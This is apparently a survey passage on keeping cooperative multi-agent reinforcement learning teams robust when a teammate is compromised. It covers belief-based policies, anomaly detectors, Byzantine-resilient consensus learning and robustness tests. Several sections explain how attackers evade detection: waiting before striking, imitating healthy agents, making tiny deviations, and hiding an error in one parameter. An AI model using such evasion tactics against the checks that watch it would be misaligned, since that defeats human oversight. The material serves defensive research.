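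In the crate game, lifting together earns 12 if B is healthy and −18 if an attacker controls B, while pushing together earns 6 if B is healthy and 0 if not. Which plan has the higher average reward depends on how likely A thinks it is that an attacker controls B.

| B's behaviour so far | A's belief | Average if they plan to lift | Average if they plan to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing observed yet** | 0.10 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
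| **One odd action** | 0.57 | −5.1 | 2.6 |
| **Two odd actions** | 0.94 | −16.2 | 0.4 |

A should switch to pushing once its belief exceeds 1/4, the same threshold as for κ. The values in the last column hold only if a healthy B switches too. If B doesn't realise that A has lost trust in it, B lifts while A pushes, and they earn 0. Each agent's beliefs are private because they depend on what it has seen, so acting on them can cause a coordination failure even when B is healthy.

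### An attacker that waits

Suppose the attacker behaves normally for ten steps and strikes when the robots reach the crate. If A still assumes that a compromised robot acts oddly 60% of the time, ten ordinary actions lower its belief to about 0.00002. A therefore lifts, and the crate tips over. It would then take four odd actions in a row to bring the belief back above 1/4.

If A knows that an attacker would wait, it learns nothing from the ten ordinary actions, because both types would produce them, and its belief stays at 0.1. A still lifts, since 9 is better than 5.4, and still loses 18 if B is compromised. With a prior of 0.3, though, A would push if it expected an attacker to wait, but would trust B and lift if it expected constant misbehaviour.

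A good model of the attacker keeps the team from wrongly trusting a compromised teammate, but it can't identify one that has done nothing unusual yet. Before the first harmful action, the team can rely only on its prior belief about which teammates are compromised.

### Acting on the prior or on the current belief

Li, Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of robust policy. An ex ante policy maximises the team's average return under the prior p(θ), where θ is the list of types:

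Σ p(θ) min V_θ(s)

Here V_θ(s) is the expected return from state s with types θ, and the minimum is over the attacker's policies. An ex interim policy uses the belief given the history H instead:

Σ p(θ | H) min V_θ(s)

In the table above, an ex ante robot would keep lifting after two odd actions because it still uses the prior of 0.1. With a prior of 0.3, it would keep pushing even with a partner that had proved reliable.

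They aim for an ex interim robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In it, agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, no healthy agent can do better under its belief by changing its own policy, and the attacker does as much damage as it can for each set of types. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if policies are stationary and the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, though the agents may have to randomise.

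These definitions make the two kinds of policy more different than they have to be. The ex ante policy defined here takes the history as an input but weighs the types as if the history had revealed nothing about them. However, a team can decide before the episode to push if B acts oddly. A policy with a memory can learn this rule from its average return under the prior alone, and would then react to evidence without computing a belief.

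### Learning with beliefs

The value of an executed joint action now depends on the belief b as well as the state. The robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation, named partly after John Harsanyi, who introduced games with hidden types, extends the ordinary recursion:

Q(s, ā, b) = R(s, ā) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, ā) Σ b′(θ) Σ π̄(ā′ | b′, θ) Q(s′, ā′, b′)

The sums run over next states s′, types θ and next executed actions ā′. The updated belief is b′, and π̄ combines the healthy agents' policies with the attacker's policy for the compromised one. The robust value uses the team policy that maximizes the right-hand side and the attacker policy that minimizes it.

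As with the κ-operator, each update shrinks the difference between two tables by the factor γ, so the values converge. The proof assumes a finite number of beliefs, but Bayes' rule can produce a new belief after every action, so in practice a table could store only rounded beliefs.

For larger problems, Li, Guo and colleagues use an actor-critic algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, which trains policies with the help of a critic.

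1. It draws the types. Half the episodes have no attacker, and in the rest one agent, chosen at random, is compromised.
2. It runs an episode in which the healthy agents act on their observations and beliefs, and the attacker replaces the compromised agent's actions.
3. It trains the critic on the executed actions and a belief network on the true types, which the simulator knows.
4. It adjusts the attacker to lower the return. In every fifth or tenth round, it also adjusts the team to raise it.

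The belief network is necessary because Bayes' rule requires the teammates' policies, which an agent can't look up after deployment. The network also learns how common attackers are in training, so without a correction it will greatly overestimate the chance of an attack if attackers are rarer in deployment. For example, if half of training episodes have an attacker but only one in a thousand real episodes does, an output of 0.9 for "someone is compromised" should be about 0.009.

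The attacker learns faster than the team so that it stays close to the worst-case response to the team's policy. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that this two-timescale scheme converges with probability one if the ratio of the team's learning rate to the attacker's goes to zero. They also assume that a globally stable equilibrium exists, which is much of what one would want to prove. In their experiments, raising the attacker's learning rate made training unstable in the simplest game, so they gave the attacker more updates instead. The ratio stayed at five or ten attacker updates per team update, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

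### When the belief never settles

According to their dominance result, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against a worst-case attacker as time goes to infinity, whatever the true types are. The first step of the proof is to argue that beliefs updated by Bayes' rule eventually converge to the true types, provided that the prior gave each possibility a nonzero probability. An agent that knows the types should then do at least as well as one that keeps averaging over them.

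Beliefs converge only if healthy and compromised agents behave differently. If a compromised agent imitates a healthy one perfectly, each observation multiplies the odds by 1 and the belief stays at the prior. This is harmless if the imitation never ends, but an attacker can also deviate very slightly, and a rare odd action at the right moment may do all the damage it needs. Such small deviations take much longer to detect. Suppose a healthy robot acts oddly 5% of the time. If a compromised robot does so 60% of the time, A needs about four observations on average to raise its belief that the robot is compromised from 0.1 to 0.9. If the compromised robot does so 6% of the time, A needs about 4,400, even if it knows both rates exactly.

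Discounting makes the limit even less useful. In the StarCraft experiments, γ was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The return therefore depends mostly on the next few dozen steps, and a guarantee about the distant future has little bearing on it.

The second part of the proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the equilibrium is the best joint policy for the true types. It need not be, as the heads-or-tails game showed. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rank the two policies by average return under the prior, even in the limit.

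### Attackers that come and go

The model allows one attacker per episode and keeps each agent's type fixed until the episode ends. Li, Guo and colleagues describe extending it to several attackers and to intermittent attacks as straightforward. With several attackers, the belief must cover every possible group of compromised agents, and the number of groups grows quickly, as in the drone example.

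Intermittent attacks require a different update. Suppose, as in the earlier example of spells, that a healthy agent fails with probability 0.01 per step and a failed one recovers with probability 0.09. Before each observation, the belief b must first become

0.01 (1 − b) + 0.91 b

and only then does Bayes' rule apply. With the same probabilities of odd actions as before, the belief no longer falls towards zero during good behaviour. After ten ordinary actions it levels off, so that A always expects a failure at the next step with a probability of about 0.016. One odd action then raises the belief to 0.16 and a second to 0.69. In the model with fixed types, the belief after ten ordinary actions and one odd one would be only 0.0002.

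If failures are drawn independently at each step, beliefs about which teammate is compromised are useless for planning. This helps explain why the method performed worse than MARTA when any agent could fail at any step.

### Results in three environments

In the matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. A healthy agent should coordinate with a reliable partner, but against a hostile one it can do no better than randomise and score about 50. The other tests were foraging with four agents and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. After training, Li, Guo and colleagues froze each team and trained a new attacker against every agent in turn, with five training runs per method.

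| | Best achievable under attack | EIR-MAPPO's gain over the baselines, averaged over all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Matrix game** | 50 | 5.81% |
| **Foraging** | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| **StarCraft** | 20 | 25.45% |

EIR-MAPPO came close to the achievable maximum under the worst-case attack in all three environments. Without an attack, it did about as well as plain MAPPO. It also matched an idealised version that knew each agent's true type, so having to infer the types reduced its performance little. The attackers trained against teams that had already finished learning, so they could have discovered the benefit of imitating a cooperative agent, although a learned attacker may miss a strategy that requires a long wait.

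The attacks in the last column also included random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other teams. EIR-MAPPO coped with noisy observations even though it hadn't trained on them. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that an agent misled by noise takes bad actions, which its teammates had already learned to handle. A method designed for noisy observations didn't cope with hostile actions.

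In StarCraft, the team trained on the prior was easily misled. When the hostile marine advanced, two damaged marines mistook this for help and retreated, which left a weaker ally exposed. The team with beliefs concentrated its fire, and a healthy marine moved forward to shield the weak ones.

These gains may not all come from beliefs. The baseline trained on the prior was the same method without the belief network. In the published settings, the belief network has memory and the policy networks don't, so removing it also removes the agent's record of the past. A baseline with memory but no explicit belief would separate the two effects. The attackers were also limited, since they couldn't shoot their allies in StarCraft or block anyone's path in the foraging test, which turned collisions off.

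### Scoring how normal a teammate looks

A detector can watch a team that has already finished training. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent train a network to predict every teammate's next action from its own observations. If p is the predicted distribution and a the action the teammate takes, the normality score for the step is

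log [ p(a) / max p ]

where the maximum is over all actions. If the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the likeliest action scores 0 and the least likely one −1.8. If all actions are equally likely, each of them scores 0, so an unsure detector doesn't blame anyone. The agent averages the scores over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

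The detector learns only what healthy behaviour looks like, so unlike Bayes' rule, it needs no model of the attacker. However, it measures how unusual a teammate's behaviour is, not the probability that the teammate is compromised.

Kazari and colleagues measure detection accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Across two StarCraft battles, a chase and a foraging task, the AUC was at least 0.979 when the attacker chose the worst actions, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when the attacker tampered with the victim's observations.

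In the larger battle, when the attacks began at the start of the episode, the detector caught both in under ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detecting attacks that began later took up to about 20 steps, out of a maximum of 150. In the chase, detection took up a larger share of the 25-step episodes, because the agents' first moves are nearly random and so look much like an attack.

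When attacks are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal episodes and one episode in a thousand contains an attack, only about one alarm in eleven is real, even if it catches every attack.

The length of the averaging window creates another trade-off, between detection speed and false alarms. Suppose normal steps score −0.1, attacked steps score −2 and the threshold is −0.5. If the attack begins after 90 normal steps, an average over the whole episode needs 25 attacked steps to cross the threshold, while a ten-step average needs three. But averages over short windows are noisier, so they need a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. In the larger StarCraft battle, the lower threshold made detection slower overall with short windows.

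### Forgetting past good behaviour

For continuous actions, such as motor forces, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. If an action has d components, a healthy agent's score z then has mean −d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2) in every state. The detector adds up the departures from this mean with a method called CUSUM:

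c ← max { 0, c + (−d/2 − z) / √(d/2) − w }

The allowance w absorbs ordinary variation, and the detector raises an alarm when c passes a threshold. Because c never falls below zero, a long period of good behaviour doesn't delay the alarm if the agent later starts to misbehave. A second sum catches scores that are too high, as when an attacker copies the predicted action more exactly than a healthy agent would.

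The table shows the team's return and the detector's AUC in two of the four tests. In Multiwalker, five robots carry a package, and in Tag, three agents chase a fourth.

| Attack on one agent | Multiwalker return | AUC | Tag return | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −12.7 | – | 101.8 | – |
| **Learned worst-case actions** | −107.6 | 0.996 | 64.9 | 0.993 |
| **Learned to avoid detection** | −89.6 | 0.954 | 69.2 | 0.968 |
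| **Random actions** | −75.6 | 0.995 | 68.1 | 0.843 |
| **Small changes to each action** | −42.7 | 0.674 | 90.4 | 0.653 |

The detector caught the most harmful attacks within five steps on average, at a very low false-alarm rate, but this average excludes attacks it missed. When two agents were attacked in Multiwalker or in Pistonball, a game in which ten pistons move a ball, the AUC for detecting both was at least 0.98.

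The table doesn't fully support Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very little impact can escape detection. Random actions in Tag hurt the team nearly as much as the worst-case attack but were much harder to detect. Small changes in Multiwalker caused almost a third of the worst-case loss and often went undetected.

The attacker in the third row knows the detector and pays a penalty for looking unusual. The 2023 work tested a similar attacker and found that it usually had to do less harm to stay hidden. The exception was foraging, where the attacker did as much damage as one that ignored the detector but was caught only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may see too little of what their teammates see to predict them well, or that the task may require such precise cooperation that a tiny deviation ruins it.

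### What the team does after an alarm

Detecting a compromised agent helps only if the team can respond. Kazari and colleagues proposed removing the agent or changing the other agents' policies, but tested neither. Removal should work best for teams that have trained with varying numbers of agents, as Lamenza and colleagues' drones did.

The team also has to decide whose alarms to believe. In both sets of tests, one alarm from any healthy agent was enough. A compromised agent with the same power could have healthy teammates removed by accusing them. The 2025 work mentions requiring alarms from several agents. Requiring two would stop a single attacker from getting a healthy teammate removed, but a compromised agent that only one healthy teammate can observe would go undetected.

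*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) describes a way to detect and isolate faulty or compromised traffic lights that share information over a learned communication network. The detector examines each light's behaviour and communication links over a whole run and looks for lights that differ from the rest. The policy can then run again with the links to the flagged lights cut. On a grid of 100 lights, the detector's AUC was 0.982 when 10% of the lights were stuck on one phase or followed a coordinated attack. On a grid of 25, it was 0.843 when 10% received inverted queue readings.

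In these experiments, the detector was given the share of lights that were compromised and flagged that share. Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold for real use to future work. Cutting the links keeps false information from spreading, but a compromised light still controls its own junction, and its neighbours still have to handle the traffic.

A milder response is to correct actions while the team keeps running. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) does this for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours planted in a policy and dormant until a trigger appears. It measures how far each agent's behaviour drifts from normal and how abruptly the drift changes. It acts only if the drift persists over a window of steps, to avoid false alarms. In cooperative tasks it can then intervene on the whole team, because one compromised agent can disrupt everyone's coordination. Waiting makes sense when damage builds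 up slowly, but it doesn't protect against a single bad action, such as the one that tips the crate.

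## Compromised agents that also take part in the learning

Most of the methods covered so far assume that the designer controls the training and that agents fail afterwards. In Sun and Wang's method, compromised agents interfere during training, but a secure central controller does all the learning. A team can also learn without a central controller, with each agent improving its own policy and sending what it has learned to its neighbours on a communication network. A compromised agent can then corrupt what the others learn as well as what the team does.

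In this setting, every agent usually sees the state and the joint action but receives a private reward. The goal is to maximise the average of these rewards, which no agent can observe. In consensus-based learning, the agents estimate this average together by repeating three steps.

1. Each agent updates its estimates using its own latest reward.
2. It sends the new estimates to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its estimates with an average of its own and the ones it has received.

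In the actor-critic version, the estimates are the parameters of two functions, one for the value of each state and one for the team's average reward. Each agent uses both functions to judge whether its latest action was better for the team than expected, and adjusts its policy accordingly.

### One agent that never averages

Suppose five agents hold the estimates 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 for the same quantity, and each can hear all the others. If all five average honestly, they agree on 8 after one round and stay there.

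Now suppose agent 5 is compromised and keeps broadcasting 20 instead of averaging. The other four still reach 8 after one round, but their next average is (4 × 8 + 20)/5 = 10.4, and the next is 12.3. Each round removes a fifth of their remaining distance to 20. The healthy agents are at 18.4 after ten rounds and 19.8 after twenty, although their own initial estimates averaged 5.

Fresh data slow this down but don't prevent it. Suppose the healthy agents' actual rewards are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards its own reward before every round of averaging. The group then settles at about 15.7, or at 19.4 if each agent moves only a hundredth of the way. Convergence proofs for consensus-based learning require learning rates that shrink to zero, and in that limit the healthy agents' rewards have no influence.

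*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves that one adversary can make the whole network improve its policies for the adversary's objective. The result applies to actor-critic learning with linear function approximation. The adversary learns from its own reward, which it may also falsify, and follows the algorithm except that it never averages its estimates with its neighbors'. Every agent's estimates then converge to the adversary's with probability one.

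They also ran a simulation with neural networks, in which five agents on a six-by-six grid each had to reach a target cell and lost points for distance from it and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their targets. With an adversary, only the adversary reached its target. The others had learned estimates that reflected the adversary's reward, which gave them no reason to go to their own cells.

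### Discarding the extremes

The most common defence is to discard extreme values before averaging. In *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (2021), each agent drops the F highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own and the F lowest that are below it, where F is the number of compromised agents it has to tolerate. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it drops them all.

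With F = 1 and the same five numbers, every healthy agent drops the 20. Agent 1, which holds 2, has no lower number to drop, so it averages 2, 4, 6 and 8 and moves to 5. Agents 2, 3 and 4 also drop the 2, so each averages 4, 6 and 8 and moves to 6. In later rounds, agent 1 gradually approaches 6.

| Rule | Healthy agents after one round | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain averaging** | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 20 |
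| **Dropping one value at each end** | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| **Medoid (explained below)** | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

Trimming keeps the result between the lowest and highest healthy values, but the result is 6 and the healthy average is 5. This error can change the team's decision. If these values are estimates for one action, and another action is worth 5.5 to every agent, the team will choose the first action even though the second is better.

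### Trimming long lists of parameters

Agents that use function approximation exchange lists of parameters, and trimming each parameter separately can fail badly. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, s = 0 and s = 1. Three healthy agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They fit the line a + bs to the average reward, so the correct parameters are a = 2 and b = −4. A compromised agent keeps sending a = 5 and b = −10.

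Suppose the two states are equally likely and each agent averages the middle two of the four values for each parameter. In state 0, trimming discards the 5 and the lowest healthy value, so a moves towards 2.5. In state 1, trimming keeps the two higher healthy values of a but the two lower ones of b, so the agents update a as if the reward were −1.5 and b as if it were −2.5. The parameter b stops changing when a + b = −2.5. Visits to state 1 then still push a up with a force of 1, and visits to state 0 balance this only when a = 3.5. The network's estimate for state 0 is therefore 3.5, which is higher than any healthy agent's reward there. The simulation by Figura and colleagues also produced an estimate above every healthy agent's reward.

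Their remedy uses the fact that all agents describe a state with the same list of features φ. An honest update can move the parameters only in the direction of φ, by an amount that depends on the sender's prediction error. The receiver, agent i, therefore reduces the list ṽⱼ from neighbour j to one number,

eⱼ = φ · (ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α ‖φ‖²)

where vᵢ is the receiver's own list and α the learning rate. If the two agents agreed before the update, eⱼ is exactly the sender's error. The receiver trims and averages these numbers and uses the result to update its own parameters. In the example, if the healthy agents start with the same parameters, the estimates settle at 2.5 for state 0 and −2.5 for state 1. They are still off by half a point, but both lie within the range of the healthy agents' rewards.

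### Choosing the most central message

In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues avoid mixing parameters from different agents. Each agent adopts the medoid, the parameter list, received or its own, with the smallest total distance to the others. For the five numbers above, the total distances are as follows.

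| Value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total distance to the others** | 30 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 60 |

Every healthy agent therefore adopts 6. For single numbers, the medoid is just the median, but it also works for lists of any length.

The soft medoid instead takes a weighted average of all the lists, where a list with total distance D gets a weight proportional to e^(−D/T). At T = 10, the compromised agent's value of 20 gets less than 1% of the weight, and the result is 5.5. The result approaches the medoid as T approaches zero and the plain average of 8 as T grows.

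Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the result stays finite, however extreme the false lists are, as long as healthy agents are a majority in the neighbourhood. The result can still be inaccurate. Suppose four healthy lists of 1,000 parameters differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that any two of them are about 45 apart. If the attacker sends the noise-free values with one parameter shifted by 30, its list is only about 44 from each of the others and becomes the medoid. An attacker can therefore hide a large error in one parameter of a long list.

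Their convergence proof covers only networks without an adversary. In simulated running and balancing tasks, the soft medoid earned the highest average reward, and in the running task it also did best under attacks on the shared parameters. But each agent worked in its own copy of the environment, so a compromised agent could harm the others only through its messages.

### How well connected the network must be

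Trimming can stop information from spreading even if no agent attacks. Suppose four agents hold the value 2 and four hold 8, and each agent is linked to every other agent in its own group and to one agent in the other group. With F = 1, every agent discards the only value it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree.

The usual condition for ruling this out is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Figura and colleagues require the network to be (2H + 1)-robust, where H is the largest number of compromised neighbours that any healthy agent may have. A healthy agent with 2H + 1 outside neighbours has at least H + 1 healthy ones. If these healthy neighbours' values all lie on the same side of the agent's own, trimming removes at most H values on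 that side, so at least one healthy outside value still influences the agent.

A fully connected network of n agents is ⌈n/2⌉-robust, so at least five agents are needed for H = 1 and nine for H = 2. For other networks, Lee and Panagou (2026) point out in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that checking r-robustness is coNP-complete, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist. A network of 30 agents already has about 10¹⁴ pairs of groups to check. Some methods avoid the robustness condition but need a trusted central coordinator.

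If the condition holds, Figura and colleagues' linear method makes the healthy agents' estimates converge to a common, bounded value with probability one. These agents' policies converge to a bounded neighbourhood of a local optimum for their average reward, provided the compromised agents' policies eventually stop changing. Lee and Panagou say that the size of this neighbourhood is generally hard to determine, and that the same limitation applies to a 2026 method for drone swarms that also combines projection with trimming.

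Some error is unavoidable. In the example, the right average is 8 if agent 5 is honest and its reward really is 20, but 5 if it is compromised and only the healthy agents count. The other agents receive the same messages in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can recover the equal-weight average of the healthy agents' rewards. Even if the weights may be unequal, no algorithm can guarantee that more than |N| − f of them are positive, where |N| is the number of healthy agents and f the number of compromised ones. In the five-agent network, that limit is three of the four healthy agents, which is how many trimming kept when it dropped the 2 along with the 20.

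### Comparing copies from different paths

Two methods from 2026, Lee and Panagou's *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* and their actor-critic version, recover the exact result by assuming that only communication links fail. Each agent sends its estimates to its neighbours, which pass them on. A receiver gets several copies of each message by different routes and accepts a version only if enough copies agree.

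Suppose an attacker changes agent 1's message to agent 2 from 2 to 20. Agent 2 receives 20 directly, but it also receives 2 from agents 3, 4 and 5. It needs two matching copies to accept a value, so it accepts 2. If agent 5's estimate of 20 is also genuine, the network reaches the correct average of 8.

The actor-critic version tolerates up to F corrupted transmissions per time step. Any two agents must be connected by either at least r routes of one or two links, or at most r − 2F − 1 such routes, where r is greater than 2F. An agent accepts a message when r − F copies agree. This threshold is greater than F, so false copies alone can never reach it. The upper limit of r − 2F − 1 ensures that if one agent accepts another's messages, the second also accepts the first's. Without this symmetry, some agents would count for more than others in the average. The pairs with at least r routes must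 also connect the whole team.

Checking this condition takes time proportional to n³, and a designer can always meet it by linking r agents to every other agent. For ten agents and F = 1, the actor-critic version can use r = 3, which uses 24 of the 45 possible links. The Q-learning version assumes that an attack on a link can corrupt both directions in each of two rounds, and it requires r = 7, which uses 42 links with the same design. Passing on every neighbour's message also adds a lot of traffic, especially when the messages contain whole neural networks.

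Under these conditions, the Q-learning version converges to the optimal values with probability one. Lee and Panagou tested it on ten robots that had to assign a pair to each of six tasks, with one corrupted link per round. It found the best pair for all six, while trimming chose a worse pair for four. The attacker always sent 10,000, which trimming should remove easily, so trimming's errors probably came from also discarding honest values.

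In the actor-critic version, linear estimates provably converge to the same values as without an attack. In a test of this version with neural networks, ten agents had to form a circle. With one or two corrupted transmissions, the team earned as much reward as an unattacked team, while teams using trimming or projection earned less.

Despite the titles of both papers, these guarantees don't cover compromised agents. If agent 5 itself broadcasts a false 20 to everyone, all the copies match and pass the test. The other agents then average as usual, and agent 5 can pull them to 20 as before.

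### True reports of sabotaged actions

Even a perfect message filter cannot fully protect the learning process, because a compromised agent also acts in the environment, and its actions change the states and rewards from which every agent learns. Figura and colleagues distinguish the influence of messages from that of actions. Their method limits the damage from false messages, but it aims for the best policy given the compromised agents' actions, not the policy that would be best without them.

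In the crate game, a healthy robot A learns alongside a compromised robot B. If B always waits, the crate tips over whenever A lifts, so A learns to push. A's rewards are real and it reports them truthfully, so a message filter has nothing to remove. If an engineer later repairs B and it lifts, A still pushes and the team earns 0 points instead of 12. B can also lift throughout training, so that A learns to lift, and then wait after deployment, which lowers the team's score by 18 points. The assumption that compromised agents' policies settle during training doesn't rule this out.

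A compromised robot can also control which data the team collects. If it blocks a doorway, the team can't learn the value of the room behind it. Lee and Panagou's proof for Q-learning requires the team to try every action in every state infinitely often, which a robot blocking a doorway can prevent.

Every agent in this setting sees the executed joint action, so a healthy agent could in principle learn a Q-value for each joint action. It could then prepare for the worst action an unreliable partner might take, as with the κ-operator. The actor-critic methods described here instead learn the value of the current joint policy, including any sabotage.

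## How well trained teams hold up in tests

Once training is over, a tester can freeze a team's policies and measure what happens when a member fails. Four measurements are common:

- the nominal return, when every agent works
- the return under random faults, when an agent acts at random, freezes or disappears
- the return against an attacker trained on the finished team
- recovery, the return that the team earns after a fault has ended

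### Why the choice of attacker matters

Suppose again that robot B in the crate game is unreliable. The table gives the team's reward for the plans "both lift" and "both push".

| What B does | Both lift | Both push |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the plan** | 12 | 6 |
| **Acts at random** | −5 | 3 |
| **Always waits** | −18 | 3 |
| **Does its worst against this plan** | −18 | 0 |

B does the most damage to a lifting team by waiting. If a tester finds this attack with the lifting team and reuses it on the pushing team, the pushing team scores 3, although B could reduce its score to 0 by lifting. A team's score against a fixed attack is never below its worst-case score, but it can be well above it, by an amount that varies between teams.

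Training a new attacker against each finished team reduces this problem. However, the learning method may stop at a mediocre attack, and the attacker may see too little to find a better one. For any attacker that the tester tries,

worst-case return ≤ return against that attacker

so the test gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Sampling error aside, a low score proves that the team is vulnerable. A high score may only mean that the attacker learned badly. Training several attackers and keeping the strongest tightens the bound, but the tester should then measure the strongest one again on new episodes to reduce the role of luck.

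### What a team recovers from

In their 2025 empirical study, Li and colleagues measure the return during a disturbance separately from the return after it. To measure recovery, they start a new episode from the state the disturbance left the team in, and let the team continue undisturbed.

Two of their examples with pairs of quadrotors show why both scores are needed. In the first, small adversarial errors in the observations pushed the quadrotors off their targets for as long as the errors lasted, but both flew to their targets normally afterwards. In the second, the quadrotors reached a shared target despite extra obstacles, with minor collisions. When they restarted close to the target, one accelerated too fast and overshot, because in training they had always approached from further away.

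The recovery score depends partly on what happened earlier, because a team that handles the disturbance well may start its recovery from an easier state. Starting a new episode also probably clears the agents' memories, so the test can miss lingering errors caused by what they observed earlier.

### One agent against its own team

An early test showed how much a team can depend on each member. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a StarCraft team of two Stalkers and three Zealots with QMIX. They then took over one Stalker and ran 500 battles for each way of controlling it.

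| How the Stalker acts | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows its trained policy** | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| **Acts at random** | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| **Picks the action with the lowest joint Q-value** | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| **Picks the action with its own lowest Q-value** | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| **Follows a trained attacker** | 9.39 | 0% |

When the Stalker acts randomly, reward falls 84% as far as it does in the worst case tested, so most of the damage in this battle comes from losing the Stalker's help, and the rest depends on the attacker's strategy. Under the two lowest-value rules, the Stalker walks out of sight and survives. The trained attacker also hides it at first, but sends it towards the enemy to be killed once the team is nearly beaten. The Q-functions are a poor guide to harmful behaviour because they were trained on the assumption that every agent would choose its best action.

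The attacker doesn't need direct control. In a second test, Lin and colleagues changed only what the Stalker observed, so that it chose harmful actions itself. The reward fell by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 when they controlled its actions. They report that the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

Later attacks have lowered the bound further. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also disturbs one Stalker's observations in this battle. Averaged over ten random seeds, its attack reduced a QMIX team's reward more than did an earlier method designed specifically for cooperative teams, so the earlier result was not the team's worst case.

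MAPPO shares QMIX's weakness. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attacks cut the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO teams from 100% to below 15%, and neither algorithm withstood attacks on actions. A "traitor" among the marines caused heavy defeats, even though ten trained marines can normally beat eleven. A hostile member may do more harm than a missing one, but the comparison isn't exact because the ten marines had trained as a team of ten.

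A hostile agent can also mislead its teammates through its own visible behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues trained such an attacker in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023; journal version 2025). The attacker controls one agent, can't read its teammates' networks or tamper with their sensors, and earns extra reward for steering them towards a jointly bad outcome. Against teams trained with MAPPO, it did more damage than four earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the uncompromised marines split into groups that reached the enemy at different times and failed to concentrate their fire.

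### Thirteen disturbances and 34 versions of each team

These tests each cover a few tasks and kinds of attack. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues is far broader. They trained 34 versions of their teams on 18 tasks with five random seeds, and tested each result in 27 ways:

34 × 18 × 5 × 27 = 82,620

The total is therefore the number of tests, and the same formula gives 3,060 trained teams. The work took about 230,000 GPU hours. Six of the tasks use robot hands, six use quadrotors, three involve traffic and three involve voltage in power grids. The learning algorithms are MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO for agents with different roles.

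The 27 tests consist of one without any disturbance, 13 during a disturbance and 13 of recovery.

| Target | Kinds of disturbance | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Observations (6 tests)** | Random noise, the worst change at each step, a learned attack | Limit of 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one |
| **Actions (6 tests)** | Random actions, the worst action at each step, a learned attack | 10% share for all agents or 20% for one |
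| **Environment (1 test)** | Changed settings, such as the size of obstacles | Worst of 50 random draws |

One of the action tests may have been harsher than the table suggests. The learned attacker controls a single agent with probability 1 according to the appendix, but 20% according to the main text.

Teams with a higher nominal return also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances and to recover better from them. This correlation weakened as disturbances did more damage. A designer who expects only small errors can therefore focus on improving ordinary cooperation, but can't rely on this if an agent may fail badly.

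MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training. Exploration helped Expected SARSA in the same way.

Robustness to one disturbance carried over mainly to others of the same kind, such as from one disturbance of a team's actions to another. Results for disturbances of a single agent also poorly predicted results for disturbances of the whole team.

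The second of these findings rests on weaker evidence. The degrees of freedom suggest that the statistical tests use 156 correlations to compare kinds of disturbance and 144 to compare one agent with all. But 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, so the tests seem to count pairs twice. The difference between kinds of disturbance is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the difference between one agent and all (p < 0.05 for robustness) may not be.

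### Training settings that helped or harmed

Many differences between teams came from training settings unrelated to attacks. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one setting mattered more than changing the learning algorithm. Li and colleagues first varied one setting at a time, then used a regression to estimate which still contributed when they combined the best settings for each task.

| Setting | Changed alone | In combination |
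|---|---|---|
| **Critic learns faster than the policy** | Helped | Helped |
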